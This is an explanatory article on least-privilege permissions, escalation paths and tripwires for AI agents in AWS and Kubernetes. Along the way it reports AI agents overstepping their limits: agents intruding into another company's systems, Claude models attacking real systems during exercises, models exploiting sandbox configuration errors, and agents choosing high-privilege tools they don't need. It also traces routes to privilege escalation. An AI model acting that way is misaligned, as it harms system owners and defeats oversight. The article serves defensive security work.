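# Least-privilege permissions and tripwires for autonomous agents in cloud and cluster environments

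## Agents, cloud identities and the idea of least privilege

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or sending requests to other systems. Companies use agents to deploy software, repair failing services and run experiments. Much of this work happens in cloud accounts, where a company rents computing power and storage from a provider, and in clusters, which are groups of machines that run many programs at once. Agents there use the same kinds of identities and credentials as any other program.

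Two measures from ordinary computer security limit the harm an agent can do in cloud and cluster environments. Least-privilege permissions restrict the agent to the rights its current job needs. Tripwires automatically raise an alarm or halt the agent when it meets a condition that a well-behaved agent should never meet. The best-documented test of both came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

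### From a tool call to a change in the cloud

A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, turns some of that text into action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the host gives the model a list of tools and the model outputs a structured call to one of them. The host then executes the call and returns the result, which may change what the model does next. A tool can be a command line, a database query or a connection to a cloud provider.

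The tool must present a credential (a token, key or certificate that proves an identity) to act on anything outside the host. The request then goes to the control plane, the interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete resources. There the provider's software decides whether that identity may take the requested action.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, handles this with Identity and Access Management (IAM). An account holds a customer's resources and identities. One kind of identity is the role. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role does not belong to a single person and that anyone or anything allowed to assume it receives temporary credentials. Documents called policies define permissions, and customers can attach them to an identity or a resource.

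According to AWS's *How IAM works*, IAM checks a request by first matching its credential to an identity. It then gathers the action, the resource, the identity, circumstances such as the time and network address, and data about the resource, such as its tags. It compares these with the policies that apply. IAM denies requests by default. A policy can allow the action, but a policy that explicitly denies it overrides every policy that allows it.

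Kubernetes is the software that runs many clusters. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a control plane plus at least one node, a machine that does the work. Programs run in containers, packages that hold a program and what it needs. A pod, the smallest deployable unit according to Kubernetes' *Pods*, is a group of one or more containers that share storage and a network. A namespace separates one group of resources from another within a cluster, but Kubernetes' *Namespaces* lists nodes among the objects that belong to the whole cluster.

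Programs in pods identify themselves through service accounts, which are non-human identities that each belong to one namespace. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* notes that if the operator doesn't assign a pod an account, Kubernetes assigns it the namespace's default account, which starts with almost no permissions. Kubernetes also places a short-lived token for the account inside the pod unless the operator turns that off, so a program that never needed to talk to the control plane can still hold a credential for it.

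According to the Kubernetes documentation, a request to a cluster passes through up to three checks. Authentication establishes who sent the request. Authorization then checks whether a policy permits that identity to take that action on that object. In the documentation's example, a user named Bob is allowed only to read pods in one namespace, so Kubernetes refuses his requests to change anything there or to read anything in another namespace. Admission control comes last. It can inspect the contents of an object that a request would create or change, then modify the object or reject the request. It ignores requests that only read, so authorization is the last check that could stop an agent from reading something it shouldn't.

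AWS keeps an audit log, CloudTrail, of actions by users, roles and its own services. Kubernetes audit records include what happened, when, who initiated it and from where, according to its documentation page *Auditing*.

None of these checks takes the purpose of a request as an input, and the logs don't record it. The control plane receives the same request from the same identity whether an agent deletes a deployment because its task requires that or because it followed instructions in a stranger's text. Surapani and colleagues describe a system in which the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties, and the service usually has only the credential to go by.

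### A repair agent

Suppose a software team runs an agent that repairs failing deployments. A deployment is the Kubernetes object that specifies which containers should run and in how many copies. The team's cluster has a staging namespace, where new versions run first, and a production namespace, which serves customers. The agent's pod runs in a third namespace, under a service account that nothing else uses.

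The team wants the agent to work only in staging, so it creates a Kubernetes role there that permits reading pods and their logs, and reading and updating deployments. It then binds that role to the agent's service account. (A Kubernetes role is a list of permitted actions that someone binds to an identity, whereas an AWS role is itself an identity.) In AWS, the agent can assume one role, whose only policy allows it to read files in one bucket, a named container for files in Amazon's storage service. The bucket holds build logs and the last working configuration of each service.

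In a routine case, a new version of a service fails to start. The agent lists the pods in staging, reads the failing pod's log, fetches the last working configuration from the bucket, finds that the new version refers to a container image that doesn't exist, and updates the deployment. All of these requests are allowed. If the agent tried to read a deployment in production, Kubernetes would refuse. AWS would also refuse an attempt to write to the bucket, because no policy allows it.

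### The principle of 1975

The idea behind this set-up is decades older than the cloud. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a short note on an early shared operating system, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with suggesting it. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in a long tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a university security course.

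Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Neither reason depends on the program being malicious, which makes both useful for agents, since it is often hard to say whether "malicious" is the right word for an agent.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults is also important in practice. It means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, as AWS and Kubernetes both do. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow access that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

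Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, which, according to the 1975 paper, requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Teams can no longer identify the source reliably when they let an agent use an engineer's login. The agent has all the engineer's rights, and its actions appear in the audit log as the engineer's. The paper's glossary defines a principal, the entity that receives authorizations, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". This is a good reason to give the repair agent its own identity, even if its permissions stay the same.

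Security engineers distinguish two ways a program can exceed its limits. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody granted. The repair agent would be escalating if it found a way to rewrite its own Kubernetes role to also cover production. Lateral movement means going from one system, account or cluster to another that the task does not involve. If the agent found a database password in a log and used it to log in to the customer database, it would be moving laterally. That login breaks no Kubernetes rule, because the database keeps its own list of users and the password is valid.

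### Three reasons an agent oversteps

The simplest reason is a mistake. The repair agent misreads a log, decides that a healthy deployment is the faulty one, and breaks it while trying to repair it. Permissions confine the damage to staging but can't prevent it, because an agent that is allowed to update deployments can also update them badly. Tripwires help when the mistake takes the agent outside its task, for instance when it confuses the names of two namespaces and Kubernetes refuses the request. A single refusal is weak evidence, though, since ordinary programs run into refusals too. For errors inside the permitted area, a saved copy of the last working configuration probably helps more than either measure.

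The agent may also have been hijacked through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it received as data, such as a web page or a log file. The repair agent reads logs all day, and some of their content comes from outside the company. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, because an agent with valid credentials uses the user's authority to carry out instructions that have none of their own.

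Such text is hard to filter out because agents are supposed to take up new instructions as they work. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool's documentation, which is useless unless it changes the agent's behavior. They distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They also doubt that training can solve the problem, because even if a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails.

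The limits set by permissions don't depend on that percentage. A hijacked repair agent can wreck the staging environment and read one storage bucket, but its own permissions allow nothing more. If somebody has left passwords among the build logs in that bucket, the agent can reach much more than the policy suggests. Tripwires work well when the attacker wants something the task never touches, but poorly when the attacker wants what the agent handles every day.

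The third reason is that an agent sometimes notices a limit and carries on with its task anyway, with no mistake or attacker involved. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had assumed they were in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

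This result is a reason not to treat a warning in the agent's instructions as a limit equivalent to a missing permission. However, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never concealed what they did and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. A repair agent gets no such instruction either.

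Permissions stop an agent of this kind only where they have no gaps, because it may use a gap without any outsider pointing it out. This makes tripwires more important. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes one built for test environments. It uses a classifier, a program that sorts behavior into categories, to detect when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier can miss things, so it complements permissions but cannot replace them.

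During an incident, the operator usually can't tell which of these reasons is behind it, because an agent that requests production data by mistake produces much the same log entry as a hijacked one. The first response therefore has to work for every one of them, and the diagnosis can wait until the agent has stopped.

### Why agents are harder to scope than ordinary services

A developer can read an ordinary service's code and list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed set of functions, its developer declares the permissions for them, and a reviewer can check the declaration against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check because it decides its steps as it runs.

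In their own small example, a user of GitLab, a site where teams track software work, tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The minimum privileges are easy to define here, since the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The system could wipe the agent's memory and work out new permissions from scratch, which is safe but discards useful context. Or it could adjust the permissions while the agent's memory still holds text from strangers, which might influence the adjustment. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary needs access to that one too.

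The repair agent has the same problem on a larger scale. One failure comes from a mistyped name, and the next from a shared component in a namespace the agent can't read. Nobody knows the minimum permissions for "fix staging" until the agent has diagnosed the fault, so a team that sets them beforehand will grant too much for most repairs and too little for a few. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) conclude that static, hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate when plans change with each new fact. They propose creating a fresh agent for every task, giving it only the data that task needs, and discarding it afterwards. Their design is for personal assistants that handle private information, but the idea carries over fairly naturally to infrastructure.

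Cloud agents are in one respect easier to govern than most agents, because each request to a control plane names an action and a resource, so a rule about it can be precise. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that rules work best at an interface where the meaning of a request is clear from the request itself. A rule about mouse clicks is brittle, since the same click can have very different effects. This advantage is limited to requests that go through the control plane. Commands that the agent runs inside its own pod, and connections it opens from there to other services, may never do so.

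Agents also work quickly and through the night. An agent can send a long series of requests in the time a person takes to read the first alert, and someone who reviews the audit log in the morning learns what happened too late to prevent it. Requiring a person to approve every call would solve this, but it would also remove most of the reason for having an agent.

When an ordinary service is refused access, it reports an error or tries the same request again. An agent can treat the refusal as information about its environment and plan another way to reach its goal. Operators often want this: if one log is unavailable, a repair agent should look for another. But the same behavior also leads agents to find access that nobody meant to give them. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In runs inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model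 breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various configuration errors, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that flaws of this kind go unnoticed because normal use does not include attempts to exercise improper access paths. This is still roughly true of ordinary services, where an excess permission can sit unused for years. But an agent that looks for another route whenever one is closed will try improper access paths as part of its normal work.

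## How layers of cloud and cluster permissions combine

If an agent tries improper access paths as part of its normal work, its operators need to know exactly which requests will succeed. They can't work this out from any single policy. In AWS, six kinds of policy can affect one request, and different people often write them at different times. In Kubernetes, a program's rights are the sum of every role that anyone has bound to it. Some important limits, such as which network addresses the agent's machine can reach, aren't access policies.

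### One request through AWS

In this example, the repair agent asks to read a build log from its storage bucket. The company manages its AWS accounts together as an AWS organization, and the team has put two optional limits on the agent's role. The steps below follow the evaluation order that AWS (2025) documents for requests within one account.

1. AWS searches every applicable policy for an explicit denial, and refuses if it finds one.
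2. It checks the organization's resource control policies, which limit what anyone can do to the resources in an account. AWS attaches an allow-everything policy here that nobody can detach, so in practice these policies restrict requests only through explicit denials.
3. It checks the organization's service control policies, which limit what the identities in an account can do. If it finds no statement that allows the request, it refuses.
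4. It looks for a policy on the bucket itself. An allow here can settle the matter at once, depending on how the policy names the agent.
5. It checks the identity policies, which are the ones attached to the agent's role, and refuses unless one of them allows the request.
6. It checks the role's permissions boundary. A boundary grants nothing, but it sets the most that the role's own policies can grant.
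7. It checks the session policy, which a program can pass to AWS when it asks for temporary credentials for the role.

The agent can read the build log if the organization permits the use of storage, the role's policy allows reading the bucket, and neither optional limit excludes the request. If an engineer then attached a second policy to the role that allows everything in every service, step 5 would let almost anything through, but steps 6 and 7 would still confine the agent. Limits that apply to one task fit best in the session policy, because it can change with every new session while the role stays the same.

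AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes these combinations in terms of sets. Leave aside policies on resources for the moment. Let *I* be the set of requests that the identity policies allow, *O* the set that the organization's policies allow, *B* the set within the boundary, *S* the set within the session policy, and *D* the set that any policy explicitly denies. The requests that succeed are then

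*E* = (*O* ∩ *I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) − *D*

The formula leaves out any limit that nobody has set. An intersection can also be smaller than anyone intended. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows three services, including storage, and a single policy that allows her to create other users. The two sets don't overlap, so Shirley can do nothing. This mistake is inconvenient but safe, and she will report it.

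### How a resource policy can get past a boundary

Policies attached to resources complicate this, because they grant rights without touching the agent's role. For most resources in the same account, AWS needs an allow from the identity's side or the resource's side, and either will do. Whether the boundary and the session policy still apply depends on whom the resource policy names. When the agent assumes its role, AWS creates a session with a name of its own, and it is this session that makes the requests. If *R*₁ is what resource policies grant to the role and *R*₂ is what they grant to the session by name, the formula becomes

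*E* = (*O* ∩ (((*I* ∪ *R*₁) ∩ *B* ∩ *S*) ∪ *R*₂)) − *D*

A role's permissions boundary limits what a resource policy grants to the role, but if the policy grants access to the role's session instead, neither the boundary nor the session policy limits it. According to AWS, the boundary and session policy also don't limit access when a resource policy applies to everybody and uses a condition to narrow it to the role's name, even though this looks like a grant to the role. An explicit deny in an identity policy still blocks the request.

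The same thing happens with individual users. In an AWS example, the boundary for an employee named Nikhil explicitly denies access to a bucket of logs and doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. If someone adds a policy to the bucket that lets Nikhil write to it, he still can't, but he can read a secret if someone adds a policy to it that lets him, because a boundary doesn't limit what a resource policy grants unless it explicitly denies that access.

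For a few resources, permission on the identity's side is not enough. A role's trust policy, which determines who may assume the role, and the policy on an encryption key must each explicitly allow the identity. Requests from one account to another must also be allowed on both sides, which is one reason companies like to put production in a separate account.

A permission ceiling is a limit set outside an identity's own policies that no grant to that identity can exceed. The organization's policies are such a ceiling, but a permissions boundary is one only for what it explicitly denies. The team should therefore explicitly deny anything the repair agent must never do, such as reading the customer-data bucket. The best place for these denials is the organization's policies, which an administrator of the agent's own account can't edit.

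### Kubernetes can only add rights

Kubernetes roles and bindings are part of its role-based access control (RBAC) system. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, permissions are purely additive and there are no deny rules. An identity's permissions are therefore the union of the rights it receives through all its bindings.

A grant made elsewhere in the cluster can widen an agent's permissions without any change to its own role. Suppose the team gives the repair agent a narrow role in staging. Two months later, a colleague installs a monitoring tool and, to save time, lets every service account in the cluster read configuration data. The agent can now read that data too, and nothing the team adds to the agent's role can remove that access. Someone has to find and change the binding that granted it. Wildcards also widen permissions over time, because a role that permits everything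 of a certain kind covers object types that don't exist yet.

RBAC rules can also use only a small part of a request. Kubernetes' *Authorization* lists the attributes available, including the user, the action, the object's type and name, and the namespace, but not the object's contents. A rule can therefore let the agent update only the deployment called "checkout", but it cannot let the agent change that deployment's container image while forbidding it to change the service account that the containers run under. Rules also cannot restrict the creation of deployments by name, because the name may not be available yet when Kubernetes checks the request.

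The missing limits have to come from outside RBAC, and one option is to put another authorizer in front of it. Kubernetes checks each request with its authorizers in order and stops at the first one that approves or denies it, so a company can run its own service to deny certain requests before they reach RBAC. Members of one built-in administrators' group bypass both authorizers, so no agent should belong to it.

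Admission control is the more common answer, since it can inspect the object. For the repair agent, a rule would compare the old and new versions of a deployment and reject the change if anything other than the image differs. Companies used to run a separate service to check such rules. *KEP-3488* (2022), a Kubernetes enhancement proposal, brought the checks into Kubernetes itself, where they have been stable since version 1.30. This approach is slightly awkward, because the operator first grants too much in RBAC and then refuses part of it in admission control. Admission control also doesn't cover reads.

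*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) proposes conditional authorization to close part of this gap, and targets version 1.37 for an early test release. The conference talk *Authorized?* explains that an authorizer could then answer "allow if". For example, it could let an identity create network gateways only if the gateways belong to a test class. A reviewer could then see the condition alongside the grant.

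Admission rules are normally objects in the cluster, so an identity with the right to edit them can remove its own limits. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* proposes loading admission policies from files when the control plane starts. An agent that had gained broad rights inside the cluster would then still need access to the control plane's machines to change those files.

Pod security standards are ready-made rules for what a pod may do to the node it runs on. The "privileged" level restricts nothing, "baseline" blocks the well-known ways of reaching the node, and "restricted" also requires current hardening practice. An operator picks a level by labeling the namespace. The standards don't control which service account a pod uses or which secrets it reads, so they can't replace the rule about deployments above.

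Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises operators to use separate namespaces for resources that need different levels of trust, because "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". They are weak because of what some ordinary rights let their holder do.

### Rights that amount to more than their names suggest

Kubernetes has one strong protection against escalation. An identity can't create a role containing rights it lacks, or bind such a role to anyone, unless it holds a special right to do so. But this protection covers only changes to roles and bindings, and an identity can gain rights in many other ways. The good-practice guide lists rights that operators should treat with care, and the table gives the ones most relevant to an agent.

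| Right | What the holder can also obtain |
|---|---|
| List or watch secrets | The contents of those secrets |
| Create or edit pods, or objects that manage pods | The secrets and stored data in the namespace, and the rights of every service account there |
| Request tokens for service accounts | The rights of those accounts |
| Use the "bind" or "escalate" right | Roles with rights the holder lacks |
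| Impersonate other identities | The rights of those identities |
| Create persistent volumes | Files on the node, including other containers' data |
| Read through the node proxy | Command execution in pods on that node, with no audit record or admission check |
| Change the labels on a namespace | Looser pod security rules and, in some clusters, looser network rules |

The pod entry matters most for agents, because deploying and repairing software requires creating and editing pods. A pod can run as any service account in its namespace, so anyone who can create a pod can act as any of those accounts. The entry for reading through the node proxy is the most misleading, because a reviewer who skims a list of permissions for "get" will assume it is harmless.

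Kubernetes' built-in "edit" role, meant for people who work in a namespace, can give an agent more access than it appears to. The role doesn't allow viewing or changing roles, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, it does allow reading secrets and running pods as any service account in the namespace. The "view" role excludes secrets because some of them contain service accounts' credentials.

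### Effective privilege as a graph

An identity's effective privilege is everything it can do with the rights it was given and any further rights it can obtain through them. This can be drawn as a graph in which each point is a right, and an arrow from one right to another means that whoever holds the first can obtain the second. An agent's effective privilege consists of the rights it was given and every right that can be reached from them by following the arrows.

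Some steps need two rights together, for instance the right to create a pod and network access to the place where its output goes. The more exact definition therefore uses rules of the form "whoever holds all the rights in *A* can obtain *b*". If *G* is the set of granted rights, the effective privilege of *G* is the smallest set that contains *G* and that no rule can enlarge. An algorithm can compute this set by starting with *G* and adding rights the rules permit until there are none left to add. With a fixed list of *n* rights, it can make at most *n* additions, so it always ends.

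In an example from AWS's documentation, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users, provided that he gives each of them a certain permissions boundary. Zhang has no access to storage himself, but he can create a user who has it. AWS notes that María has therefore effectively trusted him with storage as well, although Zhang's own policies don't show this. María also denies him the right to edit the boundary policies, because otherwise he could remove every limit on what he can do.

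Now take the repair agent, and suppose that somebody in a hurry gave it the "edit" role in staging. The staging namespace also contains a service account called "release", which the company's pipeline uses to copy tested versions into production. The graph then contains this path:

edit role in staging → act as "release" → change deployments in production → read production secrets → log in to the customer database

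Every arrow comes from a right that somebody granted for a sensible reason. Kubernetes would refuse if the agent asked directly to read a production secret, so someone who tested only that request would find no problem. On AWS, operators can also link a service account to an AWS role, so acting as "release" might let the agent overwrite the stored builds of every service the company runs.

Returning the agent to its original, narrower role removes its direct access to staging's secrets but leaves the escalation path open. In Kubernetes, editing a workload is an escalation risk just as creating one is, because an agent that can update a deployment can also change the service account its pods run under.

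Breaking the path takes a few more changes. The team moves "release" into a namespace where the agent has no rights. A pod can only use service accounts from its own namespace, so this removes the arrow from staging to "release". An admission rule lets the agent change only the image in a deployment. The restricted pod security standard closes the routes through the node, and the agent can't relax that standard because it has no right to change the namespace's labels.

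Even then, the agent can effectively do more than its role allows. By choosing which image a service runs, it chooses what code runs with that service's passwords and service account, so it can come to do whatever the staging services can do. A rule that accepts images only from the company's own registry reduces this risk, but I don't think any permission setting can eliminate it for an agent whose job is to replace broken images. The practical answer is to limit the harm from misuse by giving staging only test data and passwords that work nowhere else.

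Other arrows don't appear in any policy. If a build log in the agent's bucket contains a password, an arrow runs from reading the bucket to whatever the password opens. Other agents also create arrows. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a graph in which agent U points to agent V if U can write to something V reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats messages as two-way because even a one-way instruction usually gets a reply, and the reply can carry an injected prompt. If the repair agent files tickets that a release agent acts on, the repair agent may be able to influence production without having any permissions there.

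A graph of every such connection would soon include the whole company, so Parisel keeps only those above a threshold. The measure depends on how far apart two resources sit in the company's hierarchy. If they share only the top level, the distance is 1/2, and each further level they share divides it by four. A factor between 1 and 2 then adjusts for sensitivity. The factors and the threshold are policy choices, and the paper illustrates them on a made-up company, so the method helps to rank connections for review but doesn't establish that an agent could use them.

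### Why no general test exists

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine, for every set of permissions, whether a given right could ever reach someone who should not have it.

The model represents a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, changes the table by adding or deleting rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects. A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that didn't contain it. The system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Before checking whether a system is safe, an analyst should remove trusted subjects from the table, since an owner or administrator can always give rights away and the answer would be trivial.

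The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Harrison and his coauthors represent each cell of the tape as a subject. Each subject holds a right over itself that stands for the symbol in its cell, and the subject for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that stands for the machine's current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order, and a command creates another subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for a chosen final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A general test for leaks would therefore decide for every Turing machine whether it reaches a chosen final state, and no algorithm can do that.

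In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither in this proof. They also point out that the paper's definition counts a right as leaked if someone deletes it and then restores it. An operator would rather know whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start, but Tripunitara and Li show that this is also undecidable.

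The result concerns all systems at once. According to the 1976 paper, it does not rule out a proof about a particular system or an algorithm for a restricted class. If every command performs a single operation, safety is decidable. It is also decidable if commands can't create anything, but the problem is then complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, contrasts this with a system Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented the same year, where the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size.

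The repair agent's graph is one of the easy cases, because its rules only add rights, test only whether rights are present, and refer to a fixed list of identities. An agent that can create new identities breaks the last condition. An analyst can handle this by using one stand-in for all the identities the agent might create and giving it every right that any of them could obtain. The analysis may then report paths that don't exist, but it won't miss one that the rules describe. To be similarly cautious about explicit denials, the analyst should ignore any that the agent could gain the right to edit.

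### What automated analysis can answer

Many useful questions are about a policy as it stands today, such as whether it lets anyone outside the company read a bucket, and the 1976 result doesn't apply to them. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer translates policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a request that would break a stated rule. This covers every request the formulas describe, not just a sample. Margrave, an older research tool that Parisel cites, can also compare two versions of a policy and show which decisions would change. This is useful for agents, whose permissions tend to grow through small edits that each look reasonable.

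Kubernetes has a simpler command, "auth can-i", which reports whether an identity may take a particular action. An administrator can run it to check whether the repair agent's service account has access to secrets in production. With the careless grant above, the command would correctly return "no", even though the agent could reach those secrets in a few steps. Finding those steps takes a tool that models how one permission can lead to another. Researchers have built such tools for network intrusions, called attack graphs, for more than twenty years, but their results are only as complete as the rules written for them.

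### Limits around the identity

An agent with no Kubernetes permissions can still open network connections. The online guide *Kubernetes RBAC* points out that a compromised pod with no permissions can reach every service in the cluster unless the operator enforces network policies. These policies limit which pods and addresses a pod may exchange traffic with, and they work only if the cluster's networking software supports them.

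For the repair agent, a sensible outbound rule blocks everything except the Kubernetes control plane, the storage service and the service that runs the model. A rule that permits AWS's storage service by its address permits connections to every customer's buckets, so the team also needs a policy on the network connection that allows only the company's own buckets. Some permissions inside the cluster can also be used to get around network policies. In clusters created before Kubernetes 1.22, the "edit" role could change the records that tell Kubernetes where to send traffic, and according to the Kubernetes project, upgrading such a cluster doesn't remove that right.

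The cloud metadata service gives programs on a virtual machine temporary credentials for the machine's role. It is available at a fixed address that only that machine can reach, and it requires no password because running on the machine counts as proof of identity. If a pod on a cluster node can reach the service, it can therefore obtain the node's role, whatever the pod's own service account allows. Short credential lifetimes help little, because the pod can request new credentials. Operators should block pods from the service and keep the node's role small. AWS also lets them limit how many network hops a reply may travel, which usually keeps it from reaching containers. This limit doesn't stop pods that share the node's network, but the baseline pod security standard forbids such pods.

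Containers on the same node share one operating system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container and reach the credentials of every other pod on the node. A virtual machine has its own kernel and a much narrower interface to the underlying hardware. Teams can give an agent that runs untrusted code its own virtual machine, or at least its own nodes. Kubernetes likewise advises operators to keep pods with powerful service accounts away from untrusted ones. Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally for fixed enforcement points at several levels, including the hypervisor, the operating system and the network, since no single hardened component is enough. However, a virtual machine does not limit what the credentials inside it allow, so an agent with an administrator's token is just as dangerous there if it can reach the control plane.

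Shared services are the easiest part to overlook. An agent without internet access may still need to install software packages, so the team lets it connect to an internal package service that does have access. The graph then contains an arrow from the agent to anything that service can be made to fetch or send. A package service at OpenAI became a way out like this in July 2026. Surapani and colleagues discuss the underlying weakness as the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the requester lacks.

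Clusters contain many such intermediaries, including log collectors, build servers and the services that check admission rules. *Authorized?* reports that anything on a cluster's service network can contact the admission services without identifying itself, and cites IngressNightmare, a 2025 vulnerability, as proof that the exposure is real. A shared service is safer if it identifies each caller and applies that caller's rights instead of its own. If the software can't do that, the team can run a separate copy for agents, with its own small role and a short list of places it may connect to.

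## Working out which permissions a task needs

Small roles and short lists of allowed connections only help if somebody knows what the agent's job requires. A person or a system has to choose the task scope, which is the set of actions and resources an agent may use for one task. This scope is usually much narrower than the permission ceiling.

### Too wide, too narrow or about right

Suppose the repair agent has to get the "checkout" service running again in staging after a mistyped image name took it down. The agent needs to read checkout's pods and logs, read its last working configuration in the bucket, and update one deployment. Its standing role lets it update every deployment in staging, perhaps forty of them. That is too wide for this task, because a mistake or an injected instruction could break thirty-nine other services. A scope that covers only checkout's pods and deployment is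 too narrow, because the agent could find that the image doesn't exist but couldn't look up the right name in the bucket, and would have to wait for an engineer.

A roughly right scope lets the agent read the stored configurations and anything in staging, but update only checkout. Some of the read permissions will go unused, which is acceptable because the agent has to look around to diagnose the fault. But if the fault is in a shared "sessions" service, this scope is too narrow, even though the task description is the same.

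Four measures show how well a scope fits a task: unused rights, false denials, added delay and the number of approval requests. Unused rights are those the agent held but never used. A false denial is a refusal of something the task legitimately needed. Added delay is the extra time the task takes because of scoping, including any wait for a person. The measures have to be read together because a scope that fits badly can still score perfectly on one of them. For example, an agent with no permissions has no unused rights, and an agent with full administrator rights gets no false denials. It also helps to weight rights by severity, so that an unused right to delete a database counts for more than an unused right to read a log.

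An agent can use a permission it doesn't need, which these measures miss. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks for such permissions in the instruction files that coding agents read. The tool removes one requested permission at a time, reruns the task in a restricted environment, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. A team with a spare copy of staging could do much the same for common repairs.

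A task may have more than one minimal set of permissions, meaning a set that is sufficient for the task but from which nothing can be removed. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services, and found multiple minimal sets for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so choosing between them is a security decision, and the paper recommends showing them to whoever approves the grant.

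### Fixed roles and past logs

The four main ways to set a scope differ in how much the decider knows and how much a hijacked agent can influence the decision.

| Method | Who decides | What the decider sees | What a hijacked agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | An administrator, before any task | The agent's job in general terms | Nothing about the role, but it can use all of it |
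| Policy derived from logs | An analysis tool, usually with an owner's approval | What the agent did in the past | Later scopes, through the requests it leaves in the log |
| Scope predicted from the task | A separate model, before the agent starts | The task description | Nothing, unless it or an attacker shaped the description |
| Scope that widens on request | A rule, a model or a person, during the task | The request and what led to it | What it asks for, and often the reasons the decider reads |

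A fixed role is easy to run and hard to manipulate, but it has to cover every task the agent might get, so companies tend to make it too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed.

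A tool can use logs to shrink such a role. It lists the rights the agent used in, say, the last ninety days and proposes removing the rest. This suits an ordinary service, which does the same things repeatedly, but it fails when the repair agent meets a rare fault. If no repair in those ninety days involved the sessions service, the new policy will deny the agent access when that service next needs repair. Misuse can also look normal in the logs, as when a hijacked agent reads secrets every night for a month. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat repeated use as evidence that a right is needed, but not that it is safe to hold permanently, and they leave each change to the system's owner.

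### Agents that use more privilege than they need

Even when no attacker is involved, an agent's log can include privileges its task didn't need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with 544 simulated scenarios and eleven models. In each scenario, the agent had three ordinary tools and three with more privilege, and any of the six could complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often, within five turns, an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

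Six of the eleven models chose a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks, which included debugging Kubernetes pods, produced some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. Models chose high-privilege tools more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. This pattern matters for repair agents because they work mostly on failing systems.

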